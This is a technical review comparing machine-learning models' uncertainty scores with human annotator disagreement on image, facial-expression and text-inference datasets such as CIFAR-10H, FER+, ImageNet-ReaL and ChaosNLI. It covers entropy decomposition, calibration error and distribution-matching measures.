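The entropy reaches this maximum when the other classes share the remainder equally. If C is at least 0.5, the minimum is the same expression without the last term, and it occurs when one other class has the whole remainder. With ten classes, this gives the following ranges in nats:

| Softmax confidence | Lowest possible entropy | Highest possible entropy |
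|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.078 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.308 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.545 |

The entropy ranges for confidences of 0.95 and 0.99 do not overlap, so a picture with a confidence of 0.95 always has the higher entropy, however the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The two scores can rank a pair of pictures differently only if their confidences are similar. On CIFAR-10H, the networks' average confidence exceeds 0.95 for 84% of the pictures, so the ranking by entropy can differ little from the ranking by confidence. Reporting both scores therefore adds hardly any independent evidence.

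### Disagreement between networks

Two networks can be equally accurate and still label the same image differently, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) calls *predictive multiplicity*. One might expect networks to disagree about an ambiguous image, much as people do. Singh and Pakrashi measured disagreement between networks in several ways.

The simplest is to treat the eight networks as eight annotators and compute the vote entropy of their answers. If seven choose deer and one chooses horse, it is 0.377 nats, and if all eight choose deer it is zero. This ignores how confident each network was. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* uses the full probabilities:

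JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

where p̄ is the average of the M networks' predictions. This is the same subtraction that gives the epistemic part of an ensemble's uncertainty, here with networks of different designs as the members. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) points out the practical difference between the two kinds of measure. A count of conflicting labels changes only when some network's top class changes, while the divergence also picks up smaller shifts in probability.

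Researchers can also calculate the divergence within a family, such as among the three ResNets, or between the families' average predictions. If each family is weighted by its number of networks, the within-family and between-family parts add up to the total divergence. Disagreement between families might seem more promising, since networks with different designs could pick up different features of an image.

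Disagreement among the networks added very little. Their vote entropy had a correlation of 0.315 with human vote entropy on CIFAR-10H and 0.421 on FER+, lower than the best single network on either set. Between-family divergence had correlations of 0.174 and 0.471. The average of the networks' own entropies had the highest correlations of the group measures, at 0.363 and 0.572. That average does not measure disagreement, and it improves on the best single network by less than 0.02 on both sets but requires running eight networks.

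Disagreement between networks shouldn't be expected to match human uncertainty more closely, because networks can agree with each other about how uncertain people are. Suppose that 60% of people call an animal a deer and 40% call it a horse, and that all eight networks give exactly those probabilities. Each network has predicted the human split perfectly, yet their vote entropy is zero because all eight have deer as the top class, and the divergence is zero because their predictions are identical. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) makes a related criticism of using this subtraction to measure epistemic uncertainty, arguing that it measures conflict between models more than ignorance.

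The conflict also shrinks as networks improve. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 1,000 ensembles, some with one architecture and some with several. More powerful networks often gave much more similar predictions, and mixing architectures improved performance only slightly. Eight good classifiers will agree about most pictures of cars and ships even if they come from different families, and on CIFAR-10H the eight agreed on 83.5% of the pictures.

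Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, found the same order on FER+ with stronger networks. They trained five copies of DINOv2, a large vision network, on hard labels. The average of the copies' individual entropies had a Spearman correlation of 0.657 with human disagreement, compared with 0.586 for the divergence between copies. Inoshita and Ueno measured human disagreement as one minus the largest vote share, so their figures are not exactly comparable with Singh and Pakrashi's. But 0.657 is well above 0.572, which suggests that how well uncertainty matches human disagreement on FER+ depends a good deal on the network and its training.

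### Where the networks agree and people do not

Singh and Pakrashi also sorted every image by whether the ten or more annotators were unanimous and whether the eight networks were. This gives four profiles:

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People unanimous, networks unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| People divided, networks unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People unanimous, networks divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
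| People divided, networks divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

The second row worries them most, because a system that treats agreement between networks as a sign of an easy case would process these images automatically, even though at least one person saw something else. They conclude that unanimity among the networks does not indicate whether an image is ambiguous, because on CIFAR-10H the networks are unanimous on 93% of the images that people agree about and 78% of those they disagree about.

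That conclusion is too strong. In the same counts, the networks contradict one another on 21.6% of the pictures that divide people and on only 7.2% of the others. On FER+ the shares are 53.5% and 18.6%, so in both cases conflict is about three times as common on the pictures that divide people. Disagreement between networks is therefore a fairly good sign that people will disagree too, but agreement between networks is weak evidence that people will agree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models also disagree much more about texts that divide human coders.

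*Cohen's kappa* puts the match in one number, corrected for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which people and networks are both unanimous or both divided, and pₑ is the share expected if the two were independent. A kappa of 0 would mean no relation, and 1 would mean a perfect match. Singh and Pakrashi do not report kappa, but it can be calculated from their counts. On CIFAR-10H, pₒ is 0.470 and pₑ is 0.404, so κ is 0.11. On FER+, pₒ is 0.613 and pₑ is 0.472, so κ is 0.27. Studies of image classifiers more often use kappa to test whether people and models make mistakes on the same images. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those in ordinary training sets, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for this kind of agreement.

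However, neither κ could have been close to 1. On CIFAR-10H, people were unanimous on 36% of the pictures and the networks on 84%, so the two must differ on nearly half of the pictures, even with the best possible overlap. Given these totals, the highest possible κ is 0.20. On FER+, the maximum is 0.46. The observed values are 57% and 58% of those maxima, respectively. By this measure, the networks match people about equally well on both sets, and κ is higher on FER+ because of how often people and networks are each unanimous.

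The link between human disagreement and network accuracy also differs greatly between the two sets. Most of the networks were wrong on only 8 of the 5,044 CIFAR-10H pictures in the second row. On FER+ they were wrong on 103 of 1,195, or 9%, and where people and networks were both divided they were wrong on 497 of 1,376, or 36%. Singh and Pakrashi reply that a correct answer offers little reassurance in practice, since nobody knows the right label when a deployed system makes its prediction. But a person reviewing all 5,044 CIFAR-10H pictures would have found almost no errors to correct.

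### How much stray votes could explain

Singh and Pakrashi count people as divided on an image if even one annotator disagrees with the rest. A picture with 50 votes for ship and one for frog therefore counts as divided, just like a picture with 26 votes for deer and 25 for horse. The more annotators an image has, the more likely it is that at least one of them clicks the wrong label by accident.

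Suppose that people slip on 1% of perfectly clear pictures, independently of one another. The chance that n annotators fail to be unanimous is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This probability is 40% for the 51 annotators of a typical CIFAR-10H picture and 10% for the ten annotators of a FER+ face. So two in five perfectly clear CIFAR-10H pictures would count as pictures people disagree about.

Nobody has measured the slip rate for CIFAR-10H, but 1% is plausible. Peterson and colleagues asked participants to answer as quickly and accurately as possible, and an average participant took about 15 minutes to label the 200 pictures. The labels formed a circle around the picture, in an order that changed between participants. Each participant faced about ten attention checks and could fail two without penalty. In *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, Jia,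 Hong and DiCarlo (2021) recruited workers from the same platform for a harder task with briefly flashed images. They had to include lapses of attention in their model to predict how well people performed.

If people accidentally choose the wrong label at the same rate for every picture, that rate can't be much above 2%. Otherwise, fewer than the observed 35.7% of pictures would have unanimous votes, even if every picture were clear.

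Correcting for slips lowers the headline figure for CIFAR-10H from 50.4% of the set to an estimated 28%. All eight networks agree on 8,354 of the pictures, and people are unanimous on 3,310 of these. If slips spoil unanimity on 40% of clear pictures, about 5,530 of the 8,354 are clear, and some 2,220 of those are in the "divided" group only because of slips. That leaves about 2,830 that really divide people. The same correction lowers the FER+ figure only from 33.5% to 31%, which reverses the order of the two sets. The larger uncorrected figure for CIFAR-10H may therefore reflect the number of annotators more than the networks. With a slip rate of 0.5%, the corrected CIFAR-10H figure would be 41%. These estimates assume that truly ambiguous pictures never get unanimous votes.

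Accidental clicks, or slips, cannot account for all the disagreement. About 5% of individual CIFAR-10H labels are wrong, more than any uniform slip rate could produce. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, found that people most often confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and cars with trucks, whereas slips would also land on unrelated categories. A threshold, such as counting people as divided only if at least a tenth of them dissent, would separate slips from real disagreement better than requiring unanimity does.

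### What a confidence threshold lets through

A common safeguard is to accept a prediction automatically if its confidence is high enough. Singh and Pakrashi tried a threshold of 0.95 on the networks' average confidence. Above it, the networks almost never contradicted one another, but some human disagreement remained:

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images above the threshold | 84.0% | 49.1% |
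| Average human vote entropy, all images | 0.075 | 0.247 |
| Average human vote entropy, above the threshold | 0.057 | 0.156 |
| Average vote entropy of the networks, above the threshold | 0.009 | 0.015 |

On the 0-to-1 entropy scale, one dissenter among 51 annotators gives 0.042 and two who choose the same wrong label give 0.072, so the average accepted CIFAR-10H picture has between one and two dissenters. The average for accepted FER+ faces, 0.156, is what one dissenter among ten produces. Some accepted images must have divided people much more, but the typical one did not split them evenly.

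Singh and Pakrashi write that the images people found ambiguous "largely end up above the threshold". Their averages support this for CIFAR-10H, where the accepted pictures contain about 64% of the set's vote entropy. On FER+ the accepted faces contain only about 31%. The threshold there would send half of the faces to reviewers, and that half would contain more than two thirds of the vote entropy. A random half would contain only about half of it, so the networks' confidence does help, but reviewing that many faces would take a lot of time.

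In *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, Wang, Li and Wang (2026) tested four public networks on video clips of facial expressions with ten annotator votes each. The networks were well calibrated on clips that annotators agreed about, but became more overconfident as disagreement grew. A clip whose votes split 6, 2 and 2 can have the same majority label as a unanimous one, and the networks' confidence did not distinguish the two well enough.

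### Why the correlations are higher for faces

Singh and Pakrashi point to the training labels. FER+ labels come from a majority of several annotators and CIFAR-10 labels do not, so the FER+ networks may have learned something about how the crowd judges. This could happen even with hard labels. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain kind of face fear and 40% would call it surprise. A panel of ten, with ties settled at random, would choose fear about 73% of the time. A network trained on many such faces and their labels should learn to give fear a probability of about 0.73, which is too certain but still indicates that the face is ambiguous.

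The results of Inoshita and Ueno fit this account. A network they trained on the full vote shares reached a correlation of 0.671, only slightly above the 0.657 of the ensemble trained on hard labels. Training on hard labels seems to have already captured most of what a network could learn about ambiguity from the votes.

But majority voting itself can hardly explain the difference between the two sets. The majority of CIFAR-10H annotators almost always chooses the official label, so replacing the official CIFAR-10 labels with majority votes of that quality would change few training targets. The sets differ in how often annotators split almost evenly over an image, and that depends on the images, faces in one set and small pictures of objects in the other, rather than on the labelling procedure.

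This favours the other explanation, that human disagreement varies more in FER+. Average vote entropy is 0.247 there, about what two voters in ten choosing the same alternative label would give, and 0.075 on CIFAR-10H, equivalent to about two in 51. A narrow range of human scores lowers a correlation even if the networks are just as good. Many CIFAR-10H pictures differ only in having zero, one or two dissenters, and accidental clicks, which no network could predict, may decide much of their order. FER+ correlations are still higher, even though ten votes measure disagreement about each face less precisely than 51 would, which tends to lower them.

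Differences between classes may also contribute. On FER+, people disagree most about contempt, disgust and fear, and on CIFAR-10H about deer and cats. The networks disagree less than people overall, but their disagreement ranks the classes in the same order. A network could therefore reach a moderate correlation by giving less certain predictions for every face that looks contemptuous, even if it didn't distinguish the harder contemptuous faces from the easier ones. Correlations within each class would show how much of the 0.41 to 0.55 comes from differences between classes. To test the effect of spread, researchers could draw a sample of FER+ faces with as little disagreement as CIFAR-10H and see whether the correlation falls to the CIFAR-10H level.

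## Nineteen uncertainty estimators on ImageNet

Researchers have proposed many more ways to estimate a network's uncertainty than the few compared so far, and one of them might match people better. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested nineteen under equal conditions on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and far more varied. On ImageNet, almost all had rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 with human disagreement. They also found that the usual formula fails to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Later work has partly confirmed this result but narrowed its scope.

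### The networks and the human labels

For ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues started every method from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and trained for another 50 passes through the data. They tuned each method separately and ran the best settings with five random seeds. The baseline, an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy, classified 78.5% of the test photographs correctly. One of the nineteen methods had memory and stability problems on ImageNet, so the results cover the other eighteen.

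Twelve of the methods, including deep ensembles and MC dropout, produce several predictions per image or a whole distribution of them. There are many ways to condense these into one score, such as taking the entropy of the average prediction or the variance between predictions. Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen ways and reported the best one for each method, which favours these twelve.

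The human reference was *ImageNet-ReaL*, the new set of labels that *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) introduced for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. People can't choose sensibly from a thousand classes at once, so six networks first proposed labels for each photograph. Five raters then saw the photograph with up to eight candidate labels and answered yes, no or maybe to each. Mucsányi and colleagues measured human disagreement as the entropy of the resulting label shares.

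This entropy can be high even when no rater is in doubt. If all five raters confirm that a photograph shows a desk, a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, each label gets a quarter of the total and the entropy is 1.386 nats. Synonymous classes, such as ImageNet's "sunglass" and "sunglasses", can also raise it. Beyer and colleagues found several objects or synonymous labels in about 29% of the photographs they relabelled, and Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that a third of the validation photographs need more than one label. A network trained on single labels may also split its probability between monitor and keyboard, so part of the correlation could come from the number of objects in the picture.

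A second complication is that only 24,889 photographs went to raters, because Beyer and colleagues kept the original label whenever all six networks agreed with it. If the other half are given an entropy of zero in the comparison, the "human" score partly reflects whether six other networks agreed with the label, which alone could produce a sizeable correlation. Suppose the score showed only whether a photograph went to raters, and a network was more uncertain about the rated photograph in 74% of all pairs of one rated and one unrated photograph. The rank correlation between the network's uncertainty and the score would be about 0.42, in the middle of the range that Mucsányi and colleagues report.

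### Little gain from elaborate methods

The range from 0.37 to 0.46 includes the baseline, and some elaborate methods, such as SWAG, did worse than it. SWAG saves snapshots of the weights late in training and draws new networks from a distribution fitted to them. Even a gain of a few hundredths from a deep ensemble requires training five networks. The highest possible value is below 1 because many photographs have tied human scores, but nobody knows how far below.

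*Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (2024) uses the same relabelled photographs to test uncertainty scores that are learned in advance and meant to work on new data sets. It reports an AUROC of 0.701, which means that in a random pair of one ambiguous and one clear photograph, the ambiguous one has the higher score about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Splitting the entropy in two

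Human disagreement about a photograph should mostly reflect aleatoric uncertainty, so removing the epistemic part from a model's uncertainty score might make it match that disagreement better. The usual formula splits the entropy of the averaged prediction into an aleatoric part, which is the average of the individual networks' entropies, and an epistemic part, which is the remainder.

Two networks each choose between ship and aeroplane. On both pictures below, the gap between the logits for ship and aeroplane is exactly 1 larger in the second network than in the first, so in raw scores the networks differ equally on both pictures.

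| | Clear picture | Ambiguous picture |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gaps of the two networks | 4 and 5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Probabilities of ship | 0.982 and 0.993 | 0.622 and 0.818 |
| Predictive entropy, in nats | 0.066 | 0.593 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.065 | 0.569 |
| Epistemic part | 0.001 | 0.024 |

The aleatoric part is much larger for the ambiguous picture, as it should be. But the epistemic part is also about eighteen times larger, although the raw disagreement between the two networks' scores hasn't changed. This is because softmax compresses differences between scores more when both networks are nearly certain than when they are not. Both parts are computed from the same probabilities, so they tend to rise together.

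In the benchmark, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were strongly correlated. On ImageNet, their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that can separate the two. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Another decomposition formula gave similar results. Adding distorted photographs should raise epistemic uncertainty in particular, but it barely lowered the correlation on ImageNet.

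Because the two parts are so similar, a match between human disagreement and the aleatoric part is weak evidence of which kind of uncertainty people share with the model. If the parts correlate at 0.99 and the aleatoric part correlates with human disagreement at 0.42, the epistemic part's correlation with human disagreement must lie between 0.29 and 0.54. If the parts correlate at 0.78, the possible range is much wider, but Mucsányi and colleagues also tested each part on the task meant for the other. The epistemic part predicted human disagreement notably well, and the aleatoric part was almost always better than the epistemic part at detecting distorted photographs, which is supposed to be an epistemic task.

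### What later work confirmed and changed

Other studies have found the same coupling. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (not the one on language-model agents), found that average epistemic uncertainty rose steadily with aleatoric uncertainty in an ensemble of five CIFAR-10 networks. Photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen, did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty than the familiar pictures in the same test set. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty reached 0.91 for one model. It fell when the researchers removed the most uncertain cases. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to tell the two kinds apart, but narrowing the range of scores usually lowers a correlation anyway.

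The main objection is that a high correlation need not be a fault. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that even two perfect estimates would correlate if ambiguous images are also the ones a model has learned least about. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this. Because ambiguous photographs are underrepresented in ImageNet, they estimated the unavoidable overlap by correlating human label entropy with each model's epistemic uncertainty. The correlation was at most 0.45, far below 0.78. However, no method of any kind correlated with those labels much above 0.45, so it may reflect the limits of the labels as much as the true overlap.

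De Jong and colleagues avoided the problem by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. They trained networks on smaller shares of the data, which should raise only epistemic uncertainty, and in separate runs swapped a growing share of the training labels at random, which should raise only aleatoric uncertainty. The drop in accuracy showed how much uncertainty each change had added. For an ensemble trained on ImageNet from scratch, the correlations, ignoring signs, were:

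| | Added by shrinking the data | Added by swapping labels |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric part | 0.947 (ideal: 0) | 0.999 (ideal: 1) |
| Epistemic part | 0.974 (ideal: 1) | 0.015 (ideal: 0) |

The epistemic part passes both tests. The aleatoric part responds to random labels, but it also changes with the amount of training data, even though the ambiguity of the test photographs stays the same. This narrows the earlier finding but still doesn't support the comparison with people, because the aleatoric part is the one that should match human disagreement. The tests use averages over a whole data set, so they can't show whether the epistemic part is correct for individual photographs.

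The two teams found this error in opposite directions on CIFAR-10. De Jong and colleagues found that the aleatoric part grew with more training data. In a similar experiment, Mucsányi and colleagues found that a deep ensemble's average aleatoric part fell from 0.235 with a tenth of the data to 0.084 with all of it. The training schedule may explain the difference, since de Jong and colleagues trained for more passes on the smaller sets. In both experiments, the aleatoric part changed with the amount of training data, even though it is supposed to describe the images.

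Pretraining matters too. When De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10 from the same ImageNet weights, the networks hardly disagreed, and each part of the uncertainty estimate correlated above 0.9 with the wrong kind of uncertainty. The benchmark's ImageNet networks also started from shared pretrained weights, which may have raised the correlations between their two parts. Shared weights can't be the main cause, though, because the benchmark's CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch and mostly had even higher correlations.

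### The Mahalanobis method

One method's scores had almost no correlation with human disagreement. The *Mahalanobis method* ignores the output probabilities and measures how far an image is from the training images in the network's internal layers. For each class c, it averages the activations over the training images to get a centre μ_c. The squared distance of a new image x from that centre is

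d² = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

where f(x) is the image's activations in one layer and Σ describes how activations usually vary within a class. A deviation counts for less in a direction where training images also vary a lot. The method takes the distance to the nearest class in each of several layers, after a tiny change to the image that makes unusual images stand out more. It then combines the layers with weights learned from a mixture of normal and distorted images.

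This last step probably explains much of the near-zero correlation. A photograph of a desk with four labelled objects and a photograph of a single ship both count as "normal", so nothing in training pushes the method to score them differently. Mucsányi and colleagues consider this a strength, because the method was the best at detecting distorted photographs but carried no information about human disagreement. They suggest pairing it with the baseline's uncertainty score, which follows human disagreement. The rank correlation between these two scores was only 0.15, whereas the correlation between the formula's two parts was never below 0.78.

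The near-zero correlation is more convincing here than in the experiments of Mendes and colleagues, where DEUP also did poorly at its own task. But the Mahalanobis method was trained on distortion of the same strength as in the test. On photographs distorted one step more strongly, ensembles overtook it, and at the two strongest levels it fell below the baseline. It therefore detects mild distortion well, but it is doubtful that it measures everything a model has not learned. The pairing also does not change how well the estimates match human uncertainty, because the ordinary baseline still provides that half of the pair.

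Two scores can easily have a low correlation if they come from different sources. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) computes aleatoric and epistemic scores from the internal features of object-tracking networks and reports a correlation of 0.048 between them. A correlation this low rules out the duplication found in the entropy formula, but it doesn't show that either score measures the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure.

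### Rankings that change with the data set

Mucsányi and colleagues repeated the benchmark on CIFAR-10 and compared how the methods ranked on the two datasets across thirteen tasks, such as predicting errors, calibration and detecting distorted images. On nine of the tasks, the rank correlation between the datasets was 0.5 or less. The correlation was lowest for human disagreement, at 0.084, so a method's rank on CIFAR-10 barely predicted its rank on ImageNet for that task. SWAG, which was below the baseline on ImageNet, was among the best on CIFAR-10. The best method on average there was *correctness prediction*, which adds an output trained to predict whether the network's answer will be right.

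Most methods are within 0.09 of each other, so small changes can reorder them. The networks and the human labels also differed. CIFAR-10H participants chose one of ten classes for each picture, while ImageNet-ReaL raters could accept several. A method could do well on one set because it tracks confusion between classes and on the other because it tracks the number of objects. Isotonic regression's small lead on CIFAR-10H in the study by Mendes and colleagues is therefore a poor reason to expect it to lead on other images.

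### Learning ambiguity by contrast

Most of these methods add an uncertainty score to a network built for classification. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, instead designed a training method for images that could show more than one thing. *Contrastive learning* trains a network to place similar images close together in an abstract space and dissimilar ones far apart. Normally each image gets a single point. In their version, called MCInfoNCE, it gets a probability distribution over points z on a sphere:

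p(z | x) ∝ exp(κ(x) μ(x)ᵀz)

Here μ(x) is the most likely position and κ(x) is the concentration. A sharp photograph should get a high κ, and one that could show a cat or a dog should get a low κ, which spreads the distribution over both regions. Training requires no labels for how ambiguous each image is. The method draws random points from these distributions and rewards the network when points for similar images land close together.

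Kirchhof and colleagues proved that the best possible network recovers the true κ for every image, given unlimited comparison images and certain assumptions about how images arise. In a simulation, the rank correlation between true and estimated κ was 0.82.

On CIFAR-10H, Kirchhof and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between the estimated ambiguity, 1/κ, and vote entropy. Singh and Pakrashi got a similar 0.275 from the plain entropy of a ResNet18, the same architecture, although the two studies used different training and test pictures. Kirchhof and colleagues had drawn each picture's class from its human votes, but this hardly helped, since the correlation was still 0.28 when they used the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels.

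The same scores correlated at 0.68 with how much of a picture the researchers had cropped away. The comparison somewhat favours cropping, because the researchers chose when to stop training by checking how well the scores matched crop size on separate pictures. Crop size is also known exactly and varied evenly from a quarter of the picture to all of it, whereas most CIFAR-10H pictures have nearly unanimous votes. The gap between 0.68 and 0.29 may therefore be due as much to the narrow range of human disagreement as to any failure to detect ambiguity.

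## Comparing whole answer distributions in text inference and picture questions

A model and a group of people can have the same entropy but favor different answers. If 60% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question and a model gives yes a probability of 0.4, the entropies are equal, but most people favor yes and the model favors no. Researchers therefore also compare the model's probability for each answer with the share of people who chose it. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) proposed three measures for this comparison and argued that ordinary calibration error is misleading wherever people disagree.

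### A hundred votes per item

They tested the idea on natural language inference, in which annotators read a premise and decide whether a second statement is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *ChaosNLI*, which Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal published in 2020, has 100 votes for each of 4,645 items from SNLI, MNLI and the two-choice variant AbductiveNLI, all older collections. In one item, the premise describes an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom, and the statement is that she is sewing. It received 35 votes for entailment, 31 for neutral and 34 for contradiction.

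Disagreement is more common in ChaosNLI than in ordinary text inference, because its creators chose items that had divided the original annotators. The instructions told workers who felt uncertain to choose the best category anyway, so the votes do not record individual doubt. They also warned workers that low estimated accuracy might disqualify them, which may have led some to choose the answer they expected others to give.

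For one item, let fᵢ be the model's probability for class i and πᵢ the share of votes for it. The three measures are:

entropy error = H(f) − H(π)

ranking score = share of items on which f and π put all classes in the same order

distribution error = ½ Σᵢ |fᵢ − πᵢ|

The distribution error, also called total variation distance, is the amount of probability that must move between classes to make the two distributions identical. It ranges from 0 to 1.

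Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over entailment, neutral and contradiction, and a model gives 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The model's entropy is 0.375 nats and people's is 0.898, so the entropy error is −0.523, and the minus sign means the model is too certain. The model's top answer is correct, but the item adds nothing to the ranking score because the model ranks contradiction above neutral. The distribution error is ½(0.30 + 0.28 + 0.02) = 0.30. A second model that gives 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 has an entropy error of zero but a distribution error of 0.50.

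### The oracle argument

Baan and colleagues hold that a classifier that predicts the human vote shares exactly should count as perfectly calibrated. They consider an oracle that returns each item's vote shares as its prediction. Its top answer is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100% in every confidence bin. Its confidence is the majority's share of the votes, which is below 1 whenever anyone dissents. Its expected calibration error is therefore 1 minus the average majority share. On the ChaosNLI items from SNLI, this error was 0.25, so the majority had 75% of the votes on average.

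They compared the oracle with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that they had trained on SNLI:

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

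The oracle has the highest calibration error of the three. Its error would fall only if its predictions were more certain than people are.

The oracle's bad score depends on what counts as a correct answer. With majority labels, calibration error measures how well a model's confidence predicts the majority's verdict. The oracle is underconfident by this measure because its top answer always matches the majority's. If the correct answer were instead the vote of one randomly chosen annotator, an answer with a probability of 0.6 would be correct 60% of the time, and the oracle would be perfectly calibrated. Calibration error against majority labels therefore suits a system that has to predict the majority's verdict, but not one that has to estimate how many people would disagree with it.

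The same conflict occurs with trained models. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on ChaosNLI. A version trained on vote shares matched people better than one trained on majority labels but had a higher calibration error (0.098 compared with 0.036).

### What temperature scaling changes

Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's calibration error by almost four fifths but its distribution error by only about a sixth. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature, 2.0, to minimize calibration error on the test items themselves, so the resulting calibration error of 0.03 is a best case.

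After scaling, RoBERTa's average confidence is about right. It can differ from the accuracy by at most the calibration error, so it lies between 0.71 and 0.77, close to the average human majority of 0.75. But much of the doubt is on the wrong items, because scaling flattens every prediction, including those where high confidence was justified. Scaling left fewer items with very large errors, but also fewer on which the model matched people almost exactly. The scaled model also gives noticeable probability to the least likely class, which people seldom choose. Its average entropy error went from −0.26 to 0.12, so by this measure it went from too certain to too uncertain.

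To show what a good result would look like, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes for each item and used their shares to predict the full shares. For an item with votes of 75, 20 and 5, the average distribution error of such a sample is about 0.08. RoBERTa's errors reached much higher values than the samples' errors, with or without scaling. A classifier can be useful without matching a sample of real votes, but the comparison shows that noise in the votes does not account for most of the 0.22 error.

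In Kohli's experiments, temperature scaling also barely raised the correlation between model entropy and vote entropy. For the model trained on majority labels, Pearson's r went from 0.487 to 0.491. The fitted temperature was about 1.05, so the predictions hardly changed. A higher temperature could have changed how some items ranked by entropy, but using the same temperature for every item adds no information about which ones are ambiguous.

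### Language models from 2024 to 2026

Larger and newer models still differ from people on ChaosNLI. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 of the MNLI items to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model disagreed with the human majority on 28% to 36% of the items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The models' votes would be a poor substitute for human vote shares, because all nine sometimes choose the same answer when most people reject it.

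Training a model to be more accurate can make its probabilities match human votes less closely. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model, write out a probability for each label. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between these probabilities and the vote shares, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence and runs from 0 to 1. Before further training, the model's accuracy was 0.603 and its distance was 0.375. Training that rewarded it for putting probability on the majority label raised the accuracy to 0.699 and the distance to 0.477. The model chose the majority label more often but gave too little probability to the minority's labels.

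Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether written reasoning brings models' answer probabilities closer to human votes. They recorded the probabilities of seven open reasoning models before and after the models wrote out their reasoning. On the MNLI items, six of the seven moved closer to the human votes, although five became less accurate. The researchers then gave each model the reasoning written by every other model. The source of the text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human votes. The model reading the text accounted for 83% of the variation in distance. The reasoning seems to determine the top answer but to have much less influence on how the probability is spread across the answers.

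The size of these effects is uncertain because Chen and colleagues convert logits to probabilities in an unusual way. They divide each logit by the sum of the logits. For logits of 20, 15 and 12, this gives 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, whereas softmax gives 0.993, 0.007 and 0.0003, so their method makes every model look very unsure. Adding 20 to all three logits would not change the softmax result but would change theirs to 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Some of the differences between models may therefore reflect only the general level of their logits. A check with softmax removed this problem and gave a similar division, 77% for the model and 13% for the reasoning. However, it used a temperature of 10, which turns the original three logits into 0.49, 0.30 and 0.22. It is still unclear whether reasoning also brings a model's ordinary probabilities closer to human votes.

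Models are also too decisive when they rate how likely a statement is. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that models rarely chose medium likelihoods, even for inferences that are inherently uncertain. Their ratings also varied far less than people's, even at different sampling temperatures.

### From captions to photographs

The match is worse when the premise is a picture. SNLI's premises are captions of photographs, so Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, could replace a caption with its photograph and keep the statement. For each of 225 items, the same five people, from a pool of 21, judged both versions. They agreed no more with photographs than with captions. Average vote entropy was 0.47 with captions and 0.54 with photographs, a difference that could be chance.

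Thirteen vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, had distribution errors between 0.19 and 0.34 on the captions and between 0.39 and 0.56 on the photographs. These errors are inflated because five votes give only a rough estimate of the true shares, but both versions had the same number of votes. The median rank correlation between model entropy and human uncertainty was also lower for photographs (0.147) than for captions (0.235).

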